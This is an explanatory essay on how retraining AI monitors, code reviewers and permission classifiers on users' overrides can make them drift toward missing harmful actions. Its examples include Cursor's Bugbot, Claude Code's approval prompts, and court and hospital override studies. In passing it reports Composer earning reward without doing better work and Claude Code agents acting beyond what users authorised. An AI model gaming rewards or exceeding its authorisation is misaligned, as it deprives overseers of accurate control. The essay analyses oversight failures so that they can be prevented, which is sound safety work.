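# Risks of retraining an AI system's checks on corrections made in deployment

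## How corrections made in use come to retrain a system and its checks

Companies that deploy AI systems usually use other automatic systems to watch them. A language model writes code, answers a customer or operates a computer, and another system blocks dangerous answers, flags odd payments or points out likely bugs. The generator is the system being judged, and a check is any automatic system that judges its outputs or actions. Checks include monitors, verifiers, AI code reviewers and safety classifiers (also called guardrails).

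People react to the decisions of both the generator and the check. They undo an edit, dismiss an alert, approve a payment that a monitor had held up, or click a thumbs-down. Such a reaction is a correction when software records it in a form that a training process can learn from. An override is a correction that reverses a decision by the generator or the check. Approvals and high ratings are also corrections, and the term does not imply that the person was right.

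Developers use these reactions to retrain generators, and some now use them to retrain checks as well. Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, has publicly described doing both. It retrains a generator, its coding model Composer, and a check, its automatic code reviewer Bugbot. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the tool Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor's descriptions of the two systems predate the change and use the old name.

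### Recall and precision

A check can fail by missing something bad or by flagging something harmless. Suppose a code reviewer examines 1,000 proposed changes, 100 of which contain a bug.

| | Has a bug | Is fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If there are 100 bad cases and a check flags 80 cases, 60 of which are bad, its recall is 60%, the share of bad cases that it flags. The 40 bad cases it doesn't flag are misses. Its precision is 75%, the share of flagged cases that are bad (60 out of 80). The other 20 flagged cases are false alarms.

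Suppose an update makes the reviewer flag only 40 changes, 38 of them correctly. Precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 38%. Developers may well prefer the new version because it raises two false alarms instead of 20, but it also lets 22 more bugs through.

Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. Anyone can work out the precision by carefully reading the 80 flagged changes, but to work out the recall, someone has to find out how many bugs are in the 920 changes that the reviewer did not flag.

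Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also increases false alarms. A threshold that suits one version of a generator may not suit the next. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem.

### Reward models and retraining

A reward model is a check used during training. Its developers collect human judgements, typically ratings of single answers or choices between two answers to the same request, and fit a model that predicts them. The generator then produces many answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward model wrongly favours some habit, the generator learns that habit, so the error spreads further than a monitor's mistake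 in passing a single output.

Retraining in the narrow sense means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using examples gathered since the last version. A developer can also change a check without changing its weights, by moving its threshold or rewriting the instructions it receives before each job. Either change can alter what the check flags as much as new weights would, so it makes sense to count all three as retraining.

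### A complaint about Composer

Cursor first trains Composer away from users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor specialised a general-purpose model for coding through further pretraining and then reinforcement learning. Much of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it, so they train on real users as well.

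Say a developer asks Composer to add a date filter to a web page. Composer writes forty lines. The developer deletes half of them and types that the project already had a function for this. Software in the editor turns the episode into a training signal, and a data pipeline carries it to the training loop along with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from other people's sessions with the same version of the model. Cursor turns this data into rewards and calculates how to adjust the weights to produce a new version. It then tests that version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, in case the update has made something else worse. If the results are satisfactory, Cursor releases the new version.

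The cycle takes about five hours. Since most users react within an hour of an edit, by evening the developer could be using a model trained partly on a complaint from that morning. Speed matters because reactions are most useful for training the version that prompted them. Jackson and colleagues warn that reactions to an earlier version make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

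The Composer team does not give a full list of the reactions that count towards the reward, but it does report results. In a live comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The first two figures are themselves summaries of user reactions, and none of the three measures bugs. The team also caught Composer finding ways to earn reward without doing better work.

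Cursor's training has since changed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. This route from use to training is slower than the five-hour loop. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours, but does not say whether live retraining plays any part in the newer model.

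### A complaint about Bugbot

Bugbot reads pull requests, the sets of changes that developers propose to merge into a project's shared code, and comments on the lines it suspects. By default its findings do not block the merge, according to product documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied in June. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot learns from three kinds of reaction: downvotes on its comments, replies explaining what was wrong with them, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed.

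Suppose Bugbot warns that a test for empty values is missing in a payments folder. The developer downvotes the comment and replies that an earlier step already rejects empty values. Bugbot can turn this into a candidate rule, a short written instruction to stop reporting missing empty-value tests in that folder. The candidate does not affect reviews yet. Bugbot evaluates it against incoming pull requests, and if enough supporting reactions accumulate, it makes the rule active and adds it to the instructions for reviewing that code. If an active rule starts to draw consistently bad reactions, Bugbot can disable it.

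A learned rule can also make Bugbot stricter. If Bugbot misses a password left in the code and a human reviewer comments on it, that comment can become a rule to look for passwords. The rules' effect on recall therefore depends a good deal on how often human reviewers still read code closely enough to catch what Bugbot misses.

Cursor released the feature on 8 April 2026. By Zhao's count at the time, more than 110,000 repositories (each the store of code for one project) had switched learning on, and their activity had produced more than 44,000 rules. That is about four rules for every ten repositories, so most had none yet. Teams can get rules faster by having Bugbot derive them from a repository's past, or by writing "@cursor remember" and a fact in a pull request.

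Bugbot promotes and disables learned rules automatically, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, though people can edit or delete any rule afterwards. A user in the forum thread *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules* asked for a mode in which no learned rule takes effect until a person approves it, and for a link from each rule to the comments it came from. Bugbot also follows rules that people write by hand, for one repository or for a whole team.

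The complaint about the date filter becomes part of a weight update for everyone who uses that version of Composer, and nobody could identify it in the weights afterward. The complaint about empty values is kept as a written sentence that affects only one repository, where the team can read it and delete it.

The two products have shared a model since June 2026. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) announced in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that Composer 2.5 "now powers Bugbot". That does not mean the products share corrections, and Cursor's accounts of the two loops do not describe Bugbot downvotes affecting Composer's rewards or complaints about Composer becoming Bugbot rules. But a new version of Composer could still change what Bugbot flags, even if no rule changed.

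### Four arrangements

A developer with one generator and one check can retrain neither, only the generator, only the check, or both. This choice determines which of them stays fixed and can therefore serve as a reference when measured results change.

If the developer retrains neither the system nor its check, both stay fixed, and changes can be measured against them. If the check suddenly flags twice as many cases, the cause is outside the two, such as different users, different requests or a new kind of attack. Developers have usually run guardrails this way. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), they train guardrails on known categories of harm and freeze the parameters at deployment.

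When only the generator changes, the frozen check is the reference because it applies the same standard to every version. The score is meaningful only while the outputs resemble those on which the developers tested the check. Composer's loop, considered alone, is an example of this case, and CursorBench is the closest it has to a fixed standard. Developers need to protect such a standard from leaks into the training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of its published results for Grok 4.5 because an old snapshot of the company's own code had accidentally been included in the training data and given the model an advantage.

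When a developer retrains only the check, the generator stays the same and can serve as a reference. The developer can run last month's stored outputs through both the old check and the new one, then read every case on which they disagree. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that the security company Sangfor has put a guardrail in a commercial product through several such rounds of updating. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail that refines its boundaries with signals from production traffic, and *VEPA* (2026) describes one that adapts its rules when people give feedback on only a small fraction of cases. Bugbot's learned rules fit this pattern as long as the code under review keeps coming from the same people and tools. Bugbot's handwritten rules provide a second reference, because they change only when someone rewrites them.

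When the generator and its check both change, neither is a fixed standard for judging the other. If the check flags half as many outputs as it did in spring, the generator may have improved or the check may be missing more errors, and the flag rate is the same either way. A team that has Composer write its code and lets Bugbot learn from the team's reactions has this problem even if no data ever passes between the two. Generator and check can also be much more tightly coupled. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied image generators that score their own pictures with weights they also use to produce them, so a single update changes both generator and check.

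A developer who retrains both a system and its checks therefore has to bring in an outside reference. *VeriFine* (2026), a training method for models that reason about physical scenes and actions, shows one way to do this. It improves a generator and its judge in alternation, but measures the generator's progress on a fixed set of test cases, using a separate judge that the developers built from careful human annotations. If the training judge's rewards keep rising while results on the fixed set stay flat, the training judge is limiting progress. The developers then collect human labels on fresh outputs from the newest generator, both good and bad, and retrain the judge on them.

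### Why update a check at all

Freezing the check makes the numbers easier to read, but a frozen check goes out of date as the generator, its users and its attackers change. A newer generator makes kinds of mistakes that the old one never made, and Chen and Pan found that a frozen judge agreed less and less with outside scorers as the generator moved away from its starting point. Users bring new tasks, and a request that looked suspicious last year may be routine now. Attackers change their methods on purpose, and a guardrail that stays the same is easier for them to target. *Persona Guardrail* cites both shifts, in attacks and in legitimate use, as reasons why a static guardrail is unlikely to stay effective. Some new harms also fall outside the categories a guardrail was trained on, and adjusting its threshold won't add those categories.

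Corrections are an attractive remedy because users make them anyway. Bugbot reviews hundreds of thousands of pull requests a day, and Zhao calls each review "a natural experiment" whose result is what the developer does next. Hiring experts to label even a small part of that traffic would be expensive, and their labels would start going out of date as soon as they were finished. The developers who react to Bugbot's comments also know their code far better than an outside labeller could.

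A developer who downvotes a comment is trying to get a change merged, and a user who overrides a monitor is trying to finish a job. Neither is trying to teach the check anything. Retraining on thousands of these reactions, round after round, could make the check better or worse at catching what its builders meant it to catch.

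## What a human correction does and does not record

Suppose four developers each dismiss Bugbot's warning about a missing test for empty values. The first knows that the code doesn't need the test, so the warning is wrong. The second agrees with the warning but plans to delete the file next week. The third has dealt with thirty comments since lunch and no longer reads them. The fourth asks the coding agent that wrote the file, gets the answer that the code is fine, and doesn't check further.

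The software stores four dismissals. A training process that treats each one as a sign that the check was wrong is justified only in the first case. In the second the check was right, and in the last two nobody found out whether it was. Approvals are just as ambiguous. Someone who lets an agent run a command may have judged it safe, or may have clicked only to close the dialog box.

People who are tired, or who defer to the machine, mostly err by letting things through, so their mistakes don't cancel out over thousands of reactions as random mistakes partly would. More data of the same kind only makes the check match more closely what people let through, including what they should have stopped.

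### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Some of the most detailed figures on inattentive approval concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude Code shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, which may explain part of the gap.

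Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, which reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both allowed 110.

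| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% rate holds for working developers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't hurt code they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic paid for the study and published it while arguing for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what determined how many prompts a tester had seen before the planted one. If the fastest clickers got furthest, some of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect which testers reached the later prompts.

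Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and nobody assigned users to a mode, but the result points the same way as the experiment. I expect the true figure for developers guarding their own work to be well above 13.6% but still far too low for a safety check.

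### Training a check on those approvals

A permission check trained on the testers' decisions would block about 136 of every 1,000 dangerous commands if it blocked them at the same rate as the testers. If it were trained only on decisions from late in long sessions, it would block about 50. Many classifiers instead output the more likely label. For a kind of command that 86% of people approve, that label is "approve", so such a model could block almost nothing.

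The same labels would also distort the evaluation. Scored against the testers' decisions, Anthropic's classifier has a measured precision of 15%, because testers agreed with only 137 of its 937 blocks. Its true precision on this set is 100%, because every command it blocked was dangerous. Its measured recall is 96% (137 of 143), above the true 89%. A team that trusted these numbers would conclude that the classifier catches nearly everything but raises far too many false alarms, and would loosen it.

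Anthropic's classifier is a language model that follows written criteria, and Anthropic does not describe training it this way. Researchers have built other systems that use a user's past permission decisions to learn when to ask again or to predict the next decision. Those systems depend on an assumption about what an approval means.

### Tiredness, effort and deference

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, "I'm not going to read anything."

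People's attention also depends on what the agent asks for. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An approved deletion is therefore better evidence of consent than an approved routine command, even though the log records both as a click on "allow". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals should not by themselves count as a wish for the same decision in future.

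Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. A recorded "no" does not show whether the person objected to one command or to the whole approach.

Sometimes even a careful reader couldn't have judged the request from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. A training process would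 record approval of everything the script did, even though the user saw only the command.

Even when a person notices a mistake, the effort needed to correct it can affect whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they held a favourable view of AI. The second result is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

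Automation bias can be large even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of these drops doesn't apply to a hospital. But if a developer had trained on these ratings, many of the system's errors would have entered the training data as labels confirmed by a radiologist.

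Reviewers can also be biased against the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Corrections from such reviewers would make a check look worse than it is. The bias seems to depend heavily on the task and the reviewers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Where experts did a task like their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. Anthropic's testers, professionals with nothing at stake, fall somewhere between those groups.

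Experienced users may also shift their attention from approving each action to deciding when to interrupt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. For such users, interruptions are probably more informative than approvals.

### Rules that outlast the click

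A user who is tired of prompts can also write a rule that stops them. This allow-rule is an override that changes the check without retraining, and it applies to every later case that matches.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same because a Python program can do nearly anything the shell can. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

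People presumably write these rules to get past a run of harmless prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices silently widen what the system trusts. Someone who wanted to stop approving one test script ends up approving every script, and sees no further prompts that might reveal the difference. (Auto mode sets the broadest of these rules aside while it is running.)

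Past approvals can mislead a check even when nobody retrains it or writes a rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR", which does not authorise overwriting the project's history, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls such requests and approvals "approval-shaped evidence" and says it has found no change to the instructions that fixes the problem without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

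Anthropic's sample of fifty-two cases is small and includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It would leave out a dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. This one-sided feedback can make a check's recall look better than it is.

Asking people to set rules calmly, in advance, might avoid these problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action themselves. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote a standing rule of "allow",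 "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

The rule-writers blocked the smallest share of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action one by one (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. The second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted, and they tended to say yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133.

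Yan had also asked participants beforehand how the assistant should handle particular actions. Some answered "never" for actions that, under their own rules, later triggered prompts asking for their approval. Participants approved 24 of these 56 prompts. A check trained on those approvals would learn the opposite of what these people had said they wanted a few minutes earlier. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, but we can't tell from a click whether someone reconsidered or wasn't paying attention.

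The simulation had no real consequences, and Yan cannot say why the rule-writers approved more. The group that decided every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The people, tasks and dangers differed between the studies, but Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. That fits the view that how informative an approval is depends largely on the number and wording of prompts.

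### Judges who override risk scores

Courts have a longer history of people overriding algorithms, and researchers can sometimes compare the overrides with what happened next. In parts of the United States, a bail judge sees a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The judge can override the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city.

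A judge may override the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more or fewer people, and that preference does not measure her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Outcomes are known only for defendants whom a judge released, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing ones.

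When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, in similar parts of the risk range, and for defendants who were similar on paper. The skilled judges appeared to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were also less likely to start detaining low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a violent crime. A developer with a log of overrides would also have needed data on outcomes to identify the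 10% of judges worth learning from.

Agreement with an algorithm is no easier to interpret. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame when a recommendation supports their decision. Some of their agreement may therefore reflect an incentive to avoid blame rather than a judgement about the defendant.

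### Doctors who override drug alerts

Overrides have been studied most in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Where expert reviewers re-examined the cases, they judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Each study set its own criteria, so some of the spread comes from differences in how reviewers judged.

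That is a much better record than the judges have, and it's the strongest argument for learning from overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that even among the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates in its sample, 68.2% of overrides were appropriate. These providers are trained and know the patient, and the alerts include a lot of noise.

A doctor can be right to override an alert even when the alert was correct. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors had overridden 4.2 million alerts, 95.2% of the total. Two assessors checked a sample of 307 overridden alerts against patients' records. They judged that the software had displayed 246 of them correctly under its own rules, and that doctors had been right to override 244.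 At least 183 alerts, more than half the sample, must therefore have been both correctly displayed and rightly overridden.

In the same study, doctors overrode 94.7% of warnings about duplicate drugs and 91.3% of warnings about known allergies. But the assessors judged 86.5% of the sampled duplicate-drug overrides appropriate and only 62.2% of the allergy ones. Retraining on override rates alone would weaken the allergy warnings, which protect patients from allergic reactions, about as much as the duplicate-drug warnings.

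In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) report that pharmacists at a German university hospital checked 647 alerts, first for whether the content was correct and then for whether it mattered to that patient. The content was correct in 535 cases, but only 105 of those were relevant. One example was a warning that two drugs together can raise potassium, shown for a patient whose potassium was normal. A doctor who dismissed every alert that did not matter would have dismissed 542, but only 112 of those would have been wrong. The other 430 were correct but irrelevant, so they call for a different repair. In the potassium example, a check that could read the patient's potassium level would omit the warning when it was irrelevant and still show it when it mattered. A check that only learned to suppress warnings about that pair of drugs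 would omit the important ones too.

There is some evidence that experienced staff outside medicine also add information. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that reoffending fell when parole officers overrode a risk score to supervise someone more closely. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending among many parolees, so the result only partly reflects the officers' judgement.

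### Asking for the reason

The obvious way to learn why people override a check is to ask them. Doctors who overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease had to choose a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that of 742 overrides, 283 were to repeat the measurement, 188 to review the chart and 179 to talk to the patient. In these 650 cases (88%), the doctor wanted to do something else first. A process that trained on the overrides without the reasons would have counted all of them against the alert.

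People can also fill in such a form without thinking, since a compulsory question adds another prompt to an already tiring series. In the Saudi hospitals, the menu entry "no overridden reason selected" accounted for 37.7% of overrides. Another 43.3% were "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

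Real comments can be valuable when people write them. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise them so that staff can improve the alerts. When comments are missing, someone can ask people for their reasons. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes using override counts to find problem alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, where 11 of about 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. The team could not explain the rise from the dashboards, and technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. Interviews revealed several causes, including the end of universal masking around that time. The team could use the counts to decide where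 to look, but a model trained on them would have learned that isolation warnings are usually mistaken.

GitHub now lets developers give a reason when they close a comment from its AI reviewer, Copilot code review: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". GitHub says the answers help its product team improve the reviewer, but it doesn't say whether it trains on them. Only developers who choose "Incorrect" are saying that the comment was wrong. "Addressed" suggests that the problem was real, although a developer may also change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer. A developer might choose "Won't fix" because they plan to delete the file next week, and a training process can leave that dismissal out instead of counting it as a false alarm. None of the three options covers a developer who closed the comment without reading it, and few people would choose such an option if it existed.

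## How a check drifts when it learns only from the cases it flagged

Suppose a monitor watches a company's coding agents and flags every command that copies customer records to another machine. Most of these copies go to a test server and contain invented customers, so a human reviewer dismisses the flags. Eventually the reviewer, tired or hurried, also dismisses a flag on a copy that contains real records. The developer retrains the monitor on the dismissals, and copies to the test server now score below its threshold for flagging. The next time an agent copies real records there, the monitor doesn't flag it, so the reviewer never sees the copy and the training data gains no label that could reverse the change.

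A check that gets labels only for the cases it flagged learns from one-sided feedback. People usually dismiss its false alarms, and retraining on those dismissals makes the next version less likely to repeat them. No one is alerted to the cases it misses, so those produce no labels. Over many rounds, the corrections therefore push mostly towards flagging less. The result is check drift, in which successive updates move what a check flags away from what its builders meant it to catch. This can happen even if no one files false dismissals on purpose and each retraining looks sensible on its own.

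### Three rounds of retraining

A hypothetical example shows how drift can look like progress. Suppose the agents take 100,000 actions in each round, 1% of them harmful, and the mix never changes. The first version of the monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the benign ones. Reviewers recognise every false alarm but wrongly clear 20% of the harmful actions they see. After each round, the developer retrains the monitor. The new version no longer flags the kinds of harmful action that reviewers wrongly cleared, and it raises half as many false alarms.

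| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 800 | 640 | 512 |
| Benign actions flagged | 1,980 | 990 | 495 |
| All flags | 2,780 | 1,630 | 1,007 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 640 | 512 | 410 |
| Confirmed share of all flags | 23% | 31% | 41% |
| Harmful actions not flagged | 200 | 360 | 488 |
| Recall | 80% | 64% | 51% |

The reviewers' workload falls by almost two thirds, and true precision, the share of flagged actions that are actually harmful, rises from 29% to 51%. But the number of harmful actions that go ahead, either because reviewers cleared them or because they never saw them, rises from 360 in round one to 590 in round three. The only warning in the team's own figures is the drop in confirmed flags from 640 to 410, which a team could easily take to mean that its agents were behaving better.

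Write *w* for the share of harmful flags that reviewers wrongly clear, *f* for the factor by which false alarms shrink in each update, and *r* for the ratio of benign to harmful flags at the start. After *n* updates the confirmed share is

(1 − w) / (1 + r · (f / (1 − w))ⁿ)

Here *w* is 0.2, *f* is 0.5 and *r* is about 2.5. The confirmed share rises whenever *f* is smaller than 1 − *w*, that is, whenever false alarms disappear faster than true ones. In this example, the share rises towards 80% while recall falls towards zero.

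The confirmed share is most misleading when reviewers are fairly good, because with poor reviewers it falls noticeably along with recall. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved 86% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like that, recall would fall to 11% after a single update, but the confirmed share would also fall, from 4% to about 1%, and somebody might ask why.

The example is pessimistic in some ways. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes fall into kinds that the monitor can recognise, such as copies to the test server. If the mistakes fell at random among similar actions, four out of five labels for each kind would still be "harmful", and a classifier that outputs the likelier label would keep flagging all of them. The example also assumes that reviewers make new kinds of mistake each round. If they made all their systematic mistakes in round one, recall would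 drop to 64% and stay there. In practice, some misses are also reported, when a customer complains or a colleague notices the damage.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which whether anyone learns the right answer for a case depends on an earlier decision about it. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Their main example was bail, where courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release; *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the same example. A monitor lacks labels for the actions it let through, the reverse of bail, where labels are missing for the people who were detained. In both cases, the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve, as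 D'Amour (2025) puts it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

Medical researchers have called a similar problem verification bias since at least 1983. Suppose doctors order a biopsy only for patients whose scan looks suspicious. Every cancer they confirm will be in a patient with a suspicious scan, so in their records the scan appears to find 100% of cancers. The monitor's recall is overstated for the same reason. In round three the team knows of 410 harmful actions, all of which the monitor flagged, so a test on the labelled data gives a recall of 100% when the true figure is 51%.

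The usual way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. Reweighting can't make up for a group of cases with no labels at all. They suggest filling some of the gaps with human experts' decisions, where experts consistently agree. This helps when an expert has looked at every case, but it doesn't help much with a monitor, because no expert saw the actions it passed.

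### What it costs to find the misses

Someone therefore has to read some of the actions that the monitor did not flag. In round one there are 97,220 of these, and 200 are harmful. A random audit of 1% would cover about 972 actions and find two harmful ones on average. It would add 35% to the reviewers' workload and have a 13% chance of missing all 200 harmful actions.

Each miss in that sample represents about a hundred misses, so the team has to multiply the sample's misses by 100 before calculating recall. With two misses in the sample and 800 flagged harmful actions, this gives the correct recall of 80%. Without the multiplication, the result would be 99.8%.

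Small counts also make it hard to see a trend. The same audit in round three would find about five misses instead of two, but even if the monitor hadn't changed, the audit would find five or more about one time in twenty. A 10% audit would be more informative, finding about 20 misses in round one (usually between 12 and 28), but auditors would have to read 9,722 actions, three and a half times as many as the monitor flagged. Auditors also need to be very accurate. If they mistake one benign action in 500 for a harmful one, the 1% audit would find about as many false misses as real ones.

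A team might put off auditing because of the work involved, particularly when the figures it can see keep improving. Auditing takes less work if harmful actions are more common, and it becomes impractical for very rare disasters, which a random sample will almost never contain.

### Apple tasting

Theorists have worked out how much of this looking a learner needs. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a model in which a learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. In the paper's example, apples arrive one at a time, some of them rotten, and the learner tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out which discarded apples were good.

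In the apple-tasting analogy, tasting an apple corresponds to a monitor flagging an action, because a reviewer then looks at it. The good apples are the harmful actions, since those are worth a reviewer's time. A false alarm is like tasting a rotten apple, and a miss is like discarding a good one.

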